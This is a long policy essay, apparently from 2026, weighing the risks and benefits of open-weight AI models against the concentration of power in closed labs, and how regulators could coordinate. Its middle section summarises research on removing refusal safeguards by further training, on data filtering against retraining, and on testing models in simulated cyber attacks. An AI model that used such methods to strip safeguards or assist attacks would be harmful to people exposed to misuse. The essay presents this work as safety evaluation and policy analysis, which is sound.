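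On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two labs as sharing a position that set them against researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models. Within a week, only Anthropic still publicly held that position.

### The open-weights letter

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July. The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that open weights let more organisations build on advanced AI, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace, but said prohibition was the wrong response.

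The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common technique, but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a legitimate concern. Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), called the defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

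The list of signatories had grown past 50 names by 25 July, when Cohere joined, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that the people who use AI must control it, or it becomes "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". His colleague Gomez made a similar charge against Amodei seven weeks later.

Google and OpenAI signed over the same weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison had counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Most of the big backers had a business interest in open models, but their arguments still need to be answered.

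Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to build and share open tools for AI safety and security. The Decoder reported that the alliance grew from a handful of members to more than 230. Such tools could be useful whether or not the most capable models are published, so support for the alliance doesn't settle whether to publish those models.

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. He wrote that his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for conquest or repression. In his view, it hardly matters whether that government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also fears that people will misuse powerful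 models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may increase that risk.

Amodei saw little use in banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. Anthropic instead supports chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

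A compulsory test could still stop a developer from publishing a model that fails it, though that falls short of the general ban Anthropic says it never sought. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The report contradicts Amodei if Anthropic asked officials to stop American companies from using Kimi, but not if the company lobbied only for the measures it supports in public. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times.

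### What Washington decided

The White House dropped the harshest options, at least for now. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that officials told AI companies on 4 August that the government's voluntary testing programme would not apply to open-weight models. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on its trade blacklist over distillation.

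Instead, the Commerce Department restricted access to computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, VOA reported. The rule does not restrict published weights, but it makes it harder for Chinese developers to train new models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that such controls work only when applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

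The exemption from testing is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a test before release matters most for a model that its developer can't fix afterwards. But the programme is voluntary, and Moonshot might well have refused to take part. Officials had another reason to leave open models out, since they wanted American ones to become more competitive.

### Do safeguards survive publication?

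Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined such refusals in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models that CAISI tested.

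CAISI used only prompts and did not alter the model, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. OpenAI researchers did alter a model in 2025, giving the company's larger gpt-oss model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its general abilities stayed intact. The premise that people can remove safeguards is therefore well supported for refusals.

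A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, the researchers first filtered the training data to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter searched for listed terms and discarded 8 to 9 percent of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

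The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. Further training on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the rival safeguards, didn't restore the knowledge either.

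But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it a document containing that information. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but combining the documents with further training defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents may not need the model's help much. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if a stronger model could explain a difficult paper to a novice or find mistakes in the novice's work.

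The experiment was also small. The models were far weaker than Kimi K3, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips, whereas Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could spend millions of dollars.

Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biological datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Filtering is probably less promising against cyberattacks, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software has already learned much of what an attacker needs. So the premise about safeguards may one day no longer hold for biology, but no one has shown this for a frontier model.

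### How much risk does a release add?

Advocates of openness often challenge the premise about mass harm by arguing that a model that looks dangerous may add little to what people can already do. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing a model adds beyond that of existing tools and models. For example, a model that explains how a disease spreads adds almost no risk if a search engine returns the same explanation.

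Bateman and colleagues also wanted developers to weigh marginal risks and benefits, but noted that people can choose different baselines. A new open model might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but none compared with another open model from last month.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed attempt by a developer to measure marginal risk before publishing a model. The researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it to do as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a large budget but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. For biology, "High" means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

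The training made gpt-oss considerably better at biology. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests but did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and around 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Cyber training hardly helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks.

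According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI then published the weights. The company was judging its own product, but some of the study's flaws make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. For instance, the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Other flaws make gpt-oss look less dangerous, including the small amount of specialised training data, which may have kept it from reaching its full potential.

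Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because many small steps can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a scale of danger and society can cope with models up to 60. If each new release is 3 points more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the seventh release scores 61. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well, or a baseline that stays fixed while new models come out.

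Open models have advanced a good deal since gpt-oss. In July 2026 British and American testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once given initial access.

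One test is based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and its hardest part is to run any code the attacker chooses on the target. K3 never managed this, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. So people with full use of the best closed models could already do more damage than K3 would allow.

But the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards may do better with a weaker model that doesn't refuse, so K3 may add more risk than its scores suggest. Lower costs could also increase the risk. When AISI ran the same network simulation with other models, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

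There is less public evidence about biology, where Amodei fears the worst harm. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's results therefore don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help a novice, because a model that confidently gives wrong instructions would look dangerous on such a test but might be of little use to an attacker.

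### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The open-weights letter makes two further arguments about the balance of harm and benefit. One is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, so that they can find and fix weaknesses. A hospital's security team, for example, can check its systems with an open model without sending confidential data to another company.

AISI, by contrast, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a lab gives a new model to the makers of important software a few months before attackers get anything like it, the makers can repair flaws first. Immediate publication would give both sides the model on the same day, but it would also reach defenders whom the lab might have left out, such as a small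 firm or a foreign hospital.

The letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biology. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days, though its customers may take much longer to install the patch. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Vaccine researchers would gain from an open model too, but they would still need time for trials and manufacturing. Amodei therefore doubts the letter's assumption and wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

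The other argument is that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, because many researchers can study an open model, find its faults and develop better safeguards. There is good evidence that this happens. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. Outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

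Scrutiny still can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so it mainly benefits later models. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also imperfect. A programmer can read code line by line, but as Bateman and colleagues note, nobody can yet analyse an AI model as fully, even with the weights. A developer could also let trusted researchers study the weights without publishing them. The researchers would then depend on the developer's goodwill, which is a problem if they want to publish findings that embarrass it.

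### Whom does closed access stop?

Krikorian disputes the premise that keeping a model closed reduces harm. He writes that a lab can revoke access only because its customers use the model through the lab's own service. That power "only applies to a lab's own customers", and the people Amodei worries about were never customers. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and many can run on a laptop.

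Krikorian's argument is persuasive if attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere. If they can't, they have to become customers or steal the weights, and a lab can refuse to serve those it catches. Most of the two million models are irrelevant, because the dispute is about the few that might help someone do exceptional damage. The argument therefore shows that a lab's controls are incomplete, but not that they are useless.

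Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't stop rivals from training their own models on its outputs. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But one person familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report the paper carried, that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. If that is right, a closed lab can reduce this kind of copying.

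Krikorian also notes that the companies publishing the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly outside the US government's control. If the United States alone limited publication, attackers could still download Chinese models, and American developers would lose users to them. This is a strong objection to stopping an American company from publishing a model weaker than Kimi K3, but a weak one to keeping a much stronger model closed, since no foreign developer has published an equivalent. Keeping that model closed would delay attackers until foreign developers caught up, which has lately taken months.

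The supply of Chinese weights also depends on Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export licences for the core technology of its largest and most capable models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached.
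- It has at least two trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models do.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance or safety.

The draft would not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through online services. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is mainly protecting intellectual property and state security, so officials might still license the publication of a model that could be misused abroad. Moonshot published the weights of another model on 4 November, while the draft was still open for public comment.

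The American rule on overseas computing may also slow the supply of foreign weights. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company's next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times. So advocates can safely say that today's foreign weights will remain available, but not that foreign developers will keep publishing models close to the frontier.

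### Between publishing and withholding

Some developers and experts favour staged release, in which a developer first keeps a model under its own control and then gradually opens it. Bateman and colleagues recommend this kind of "precautionary friction" for the riskier models. During the early stages, testers can look for dangerous abilities and defenders can prepare.

Kimi K3 went through a short version of this. Moonshot ran the model on its own service from 16 July, and the British and American testers published their first results on 23 July, four days before the announced release date for the weights. This gave the public some warning, but the testers had no power to delay the release. Eleven days was also too short for most organisations to improve their defences much. To be useful, a stage has to last long enough for people to act on the test results, and the developer has to be willing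 to halt the release.

Testing before publication could be compulsory, as Amodei wants, or voluntary, as it was for gpt-oss. Either way, testers should examine the most dangerous version of the model that someone could plausibly make, because a model that refuses every harmful question today may answer them all after a little more training. Such tests are expensive. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used its own specialists and its best training methods, which a university could not match, so it would be unreasonable to require that kind of test for every published model.

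A capability threshold determines which models need that much attention and which should stay closed. Discussing Anthropic's proposals, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that rules should depend on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. A threshold can be combined with marginal risk. A developer could freely publish a model whose worst-case version was below the threshold. Above it, the developer could still publish if an equally dangerous model was already available, because withholding another would achieve little. It would have to withhold only a model that was both above the threshold and more dangerous than anything available.

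This rule would stop the gradual rise in scores in the earlier example, since the developer of the seventh model could not excuse its score of 61 by pointing to the sixth model's 58. It would work less well if a foreign developer ignored the threshold, because every other developer could then publish up to the new level. A regulator could also easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, since some of the test results for gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide.

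A threshold that allows every current open model might soon rule out some new ones. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level. They thought developers would then need new ways to keep publishing models safely, such as preventing users from training them for dangerous tasks.

### What would change minds

Any of three findings should make supporters of restriction more willing to publish. The first is that thorough filtering works in a frontier-sized model, even against a well-funded attacker who supplies the missing documents. The second is that novices with a capable open model do no better at realistic but harmless laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine. The third is that attackers routinely get the same help from closed models despite the safeguards, in which case keeping models closed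 would protect very little.

Advocates of openness should accept a restriction if novices with the model did much better than novices without it, no comparable model was available, and defenders could not respond in time. A serious attack that depended on an open model would also be a reason to accept one, particularly if closed labs had blocked the same attacker. The absence of such a case is only modest evidence of safety, because investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

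The sides also differ over how long to wait for evidence. The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested for danger before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when victims can recover and developers can learn from the mistake. It is a poor policy for a model that might help start a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be a great many deaths, and the weights would still be available afterwards.

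## Whether open models spread power

Advocates of openness say that closed models leave too much power with the labs that own them. The complaint that joint rules would shut out open developers relies on this claim. If open models did nothing to check the leading labs, excluding their developers would be unfair to those developers but would do little harm to anyone else.

Whether open models spread power depends on the kind of power. Running an open model to answer customers' letters gives a company no influence over what the next model can do. The table lists four kinds of power and shows how far downloadable weights provide each.

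| Power | What open weights provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| To use a model | A copy that the developer can't switch off | The chips to run it |
| To modify a model | Freedom to train it further and change what it refuses, within the licence | Usually the training data, and often the training code |
| To train a new model | A starting point, and a model to distil from | Most of the chips, data and staff |
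| To set the rules | Practical freedom from the developer's monitoring | Any say over laws, standards or future releases |

### Using a model without permission

Two events in June 2026 showed that people who depend on a closed model can have their access restricted or withdrawn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on using it to build competing models. At first the company secretly weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be doing such work. After protests it agreed to tell them, but kept the limits. Soon after, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

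Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in response to the hidden limits. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but complains of Anthropic that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, wrote *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) in response to both events. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to build rival software with its tools. That is less far-fetched than he suggests, since OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, though keeping the limits secret was more unusual.

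A business that ran on downloaded weights would have lost nothing in June. One that needed Fable 5 would have had to use a weaker model, so open weights only partly protect against losing access. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that British officials are studying how losing access to American frontier models would harm the country. Ng expects other countries to invest in open alternatives, much as China built up its chip industry after the United States cut off supplies, though he doubts that training frontier models will be easy for them.

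Open weights also let hosting companies compete to run the same model. In August DeepSeek raised the list price of its output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A closed lab's customers would have had to pay or change models, but when the weights are public, customers can look for a host that charges less. Microsoft and the other signatories of July's open-weights letter made a similar point about customers who fear being locked in to one provider.

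But someone still has to own the chips that open models run on, and the models that need fewer chips score lower. On the general index that Mozilla uses, the best open model trails the closed leader by three points. The best one that fits on a single server trails by ten, and the best that fits on a single chip by 23. Mozilla also surveyed more than 950 developers and found that 79 percent use open models, but only 51 percent have put one into a working product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Developers named the cost of computing more often than any other obstacle, and only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

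### Changing a model

Open weights mainly spread the power to modify models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' models rose from 17 percent of downloads on its platform before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70 percent to 37 percent. Much of this work starts from a model trained by a large company, which an individual can adapt to a language or speciality for a tiny fraction of what the original cost.

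However, the adapted version still contains the company's choices. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults. It adds that about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads, found that models with only open weights overtook truly open-source ones for the first time in 2025. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none that disclosed its data as fully as the open-source definition requires.

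### A third of the use and 4 percent of the revenue

Mozilla's best-known finding is that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4 percent of the revenue. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) explains that the usage figure is a share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models from one account. The figure doesn't count people who use the ChatGPT app or buy directly from Anthropic, or companies that run open models on their own machines.

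The 4 percent probably comes from an earlier period. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that closed models took nearly 96 percent of the revenue. Open models handled about 20 percent of the tokens in that period, and the Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla, gives that share rather than a third. OpenRouter carries only about 1 percent of world spending on running AI models. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that its users are more willing than most to try open models, so the figures may well overstate open models' share of paid services.

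But a different source gives a similar picture. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* uses data from Vercel, which hosts web applications and passes their requests on to AI models. In June 2026, open models handled 29 percent of tokens there but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending, while Anthropic's models handled 32 percent of tokens and accounted for 61 percent of spending. Anthropic's customers paid roughly 14 times as much per token as users of open models.

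Open models can have a significant effect even if they earn little revenue, because much of their benefit is their low price. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that closed models capture the high-value tasks, while open models get the high-volume, lower-value ones. According to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, closed models cost six times as much on average as competing open ones, yet had about 80 percent of the use in Nagle and Yue's data. Some buyers are presumably paying for support, security certificates or a name they trust. A lab that can charge six times the price and keep most of its customers isn't yet under much pressure from open models.

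### Does AI concentrate power whatever anyone publishes?

Amodei made a more basic objection in August, replying to Gavin Baker. Baker had said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, a claim Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote that AI does tend to concentrate power, but because of its scaling laws, not regulation. Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data, so whoever can afford the most chips can usually train the best model. Open weights help a little, he wrote, but they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips".

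His argument applies to running models as well as training them. Kimi K3 needs at least eight top-end chips to run. A start-up with 64 chips can run eight copies, while a cloud company with 80,000 can run 10,000. Both have the same weights, but the cloud company can get 1,250 times as much work out of them. If AI systems come to do most research or office work, that ratio may matter more than who is allowed to download the model.

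David Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". That doesn't explain how publishing weights would give power to people without chips. Before Amodei wrote his post, Baker had argued, according to TechFeed's summary, that the only ways to deal with dangerous AI are to let a few companies and politicians control it or to let everyone have it. He added that trusting people with absolute power to be kind has rarely gone well.

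In the post, Amodei called this a false choice because fair institutions can spread power too. He compared them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The comparison works if the institutions are fair, but Gomez objects that the labs would help design them.

Yann LeCun attacked the fears behind the proposed rules in his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. Belshaw summarizes him as saying that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. This is another claim about motive, and it doesn't answer the argument about chips. A better answer is LeCun's long-standing point that people will get much of their information through AI assistants and so need a variety of them, as they need a variety of newspapers. With a capable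 model that it is free to change, a Danish publisher could build a good assistant for Danish readers without needing as many chips as OpenAI. The assistant would still start from someone else's model, but Danish readers would no longer depend on a few American companies' choices about what it says.

Whether Amodei is right about training depends on how much a lead in computing power matters. Moonshot came close to the frontier with Kimi K3 despite American controls on chips. If followers can stay within a few months of the leader, extra chips give a company only a temporary lead, which brings limited power in an ordinary market. But if a lab can use those months to automate its research and pull away, the lead could be decisive, and an open model that arrives four months later would do little to check it. Amodei's fear of AI building AI makes sense only if a lab could pull away like this.

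His company, Anthropic, has a stake in the answer because it rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and could be worse off if power shifted from labs to chip owners. But the claim is at least partly right. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, cites estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips and finds that three companies dominate cloud computing. It warns that these firms could favour their own models or applications over those of companies that depend on them. But it concludes that governments should regulate the chip and cloud companies directly, for instance by making them serve all customers on equal terms.

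Konwinski also accepts that publishing weights isn't enough. He wants a research commons with public and philanthropic money, its own large-scale computing power and scientists from many institutions. He concedes that even this would not match the budgets of the largest labs.

### The critique in Nature

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which Nature published in November 2024. They grant that openness has benefits, since it lets outsiders examine a system, reuse it, and build on it. But they argue that this doesn't change the concentration of power in the industry, because a few large companies control most of what it takes to create and run a model.

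They go through the ingredients in turn. Training a model and serving it to millions of people both take enormous computing power. Developers often keep their data secret even when they publish the weights. Developers also rely on large numbers of workers, many of them badly paid, to label data and rate a model's answers, and seldom disclose much about this work. Even free software tools can benefit the company behind them. Meta created PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and gave it away. Developers who learn PyTorch build systems that fit easily into Meta's own.

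Amodei treats concentration as a property of the technology, while Widder, Whittaker and Myers West attribute it to business power and think governments can change it. They want governments to enforce antitrust law and protect people's data alongside any push for openness. Otherwise, they argue, the same companies will keep deciding how much of an AI system outsiders can see and what they need to build on it.

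The paper appeared two months before DeepSeek released R1. Since then, Chinese firms have repeatedly published models close to the frontier, so control of models is less concentrated than the paper suggests. Control of the chips has changed much less. The paper shows only that openness can't break up the industry by itself. That doesn't justify stopping people from publishing weights, since the companies the paper criticises would keep their power and outsiders would lose the three benefits.

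### Who pays for free models

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* explains that a closed developer recovers its training costs through usage fees, subscriptions and custom versions. A company that gives its weights away loses some of this income, so it usually has another reason to publish them.

For a chip maker, that reason is demand for its chips. Suppose a company has $100 for an AI project and pays $60 to use a model and $40 for computing. If the model is free, the company can spend all $100 on computing. Nvidia therefore gains when models are cheap, whoever makes them. Cloud companies gain in the same way when customers rent machines from them to run open models.

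Meta makes its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg defended open release in 2024 by writing that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had on Apple's. In August 2026 he called concentration the biggest risk from AI, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

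Chinese labs have a different problem, which is that many foreign companies hesitate to send their data to China. Releasing weights lets those companies run the models in their own countries, and the labs don't have to use their own scarce chips to serve them. The strategy seems to work, since Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and in August seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were from Chinese developers.

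Companies can also support open models without committing to much. Signing the open-weights letter didn't oblige them to publish anything, and Google and OpenAI signed it while still depending on closed models, as Axios pointed out. Fast Company Middle East doubts the enthusiasm of Zuckerberg, Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang because the industry's big investors need closed labs to charge a premium. It counts Andreessen Horowitz, one of the letter's first signatories, among those investors. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi is harsher, saying in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion.

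The supply of open models is unreliable, because a company that publishes them for profit will stop when publishing is no longer profitable. Mozilla's September report notes that a major American lab had just returned to open weights, so it must have stopped releasing them earlier. The profit motive doesn't make a published model less useful to the people who download it.

### The charge that both camps protect the owners

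Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that July's open-weights and pacing letters only seem to propose opposite futures. It says the open-weights letter would spread AI through every workplace and public service, while the pacing letter would make a few labs indispensable to writing the rules for the most powerful systems. According to Truthout, both letters assume that development will continue, public institutions will pay for and adopt the results, and private companies will own them, and neither addresses whether the public may refuse. Truthout doesn't allege a secret agreement, but it notes that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the markets for AI chips or cloud computing, all signed the open-weights letter.

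Truthout is right that even a fully open-source release would give neither the public nor the workers who label the data a vote on how a company uses its data centres. But a company can lose power without losing its property. If a hospital moves its records to a model it runs itself, its former supplier keeps its property but loses its power over the hospital. A law on pacing could also restrict what owners do with their machines. Truthout's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that open weights democratise AI than against the more modest claim that they give customers and researchers some independence.

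### What exclusion would cost

The direct cost of exclusion would fall mainly on people who use open models for cheap, routine work. On Nagle and Yue's figures, total spending on OpenRouter would have been 20 percent higher if every token handled by open models had gone to closed models at the closed models' average price. The same calculation with Vercel's figures gives about 35 percent. These are upper estimates, because many customers would send fewer requests or choose a cheaper closed model. Even so, closed labs could gain more from exclusion than open models' 4 percent share of revenue suggests.

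Losing the freedom to modify strong new models would probably do more harm, and the harm is hard to measure in money. Researchers would have to ask a lab's permission to look inside them. Open weights also affect the power to set rules. They help train people outside the labs who can tell a regulator when a lab's safety claim is wrong, though they don't give anyone a seat on a standards body. Exclusion would change little about the balance of power in frontier training, because most open developers can't compete there anyway.

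How much people would lose depends on the rule. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A sensible capability threshold would not affect them. A rule that stopped all open-weight releases near the frontier would eventually affect companies that keep an open model as a fallback. Their existing copies would still work, but if the leading labs kept their present pace, a fallback that is four months behind today would be sixteen months behind after a year, and a supplier would worry much less about a threat to switch to it.

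## Ways to coordinate without a closed club

Labs can test models and warn one another about accidents without forming a closed club. Gomez and many open-weight developers object to particular features of the plans, such as criteria outsiders can't see or a board of competitors, and the founders could leave those out. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, three policy researchers argued that such design choices would decide whether a regulator modelled on FINRA could work.

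The objections suggest six tests for any arrangement:

- The criteria for passing a safety test, joining the body or serving as an evaluator are public.
- Any developer that meets the criteria can join on the same terms.
- Open-weight developers and the public have seats on the board that makes the rules.
- A government supervisor can overrule the body.
- A developer can appeal to someone independent.
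- The arrangement ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

### What each test prevents and what it costs

Published criteria let newcomers see how to qualify, which rival credit rating agencies could not do after 1975. But a body that published its test questions about making a virus would help the people it wants to stop, and developers could train their models to pass. It could publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as exam boards do.

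Public criteria can still be weak. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published rules on evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the rules require an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. The check on evaluators' employment also misses recent jobs and pending offers, so someone could judge Cohere's model while waiting to start work at Anthropic. But Bak-Coleman could find these gaps only because the Forum had published its rules, and the Forum can now close them.

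Open membership stops the founders from admitting only the companies they like, but it can make a body easier to pack with supporters. In the steel-conduit case, the manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association, and the proposal to approve the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. A limit on votes per company would have prevented that. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because if Moonshot qualified for membership, an American lab would hesitate to tell it about an unrepaired security flaw. The body could give every member a vote on the rules but send details of such flaws only to those who have to fix them.

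Open-weight developers need a seat on the nine-person board because someone who publishes weights would notice at once that a duty to protect them from theft makes no sense after release. One seat gives them a voice but little power, since the other members could outvote them eight to one. The seat might also go to Meta or Nvidia, whose interests differ from those of a university lab. Requiring the board to answer objections in writing would help, but it would slow decisions.

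A supervisor can stop the labs from setting a pass mark that suits their own models, but waiting for its approval could delay changes to the tests. The Commission normally has 45 days to decide on a change to FINRA's rules, and a contested change can take 240. By then, the labs may have released another generation of models. But some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the Commission then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could make urgent fixes to its tests in the same way. The supervisor could also abuse its power, so it should have to give reasons that a court can review.

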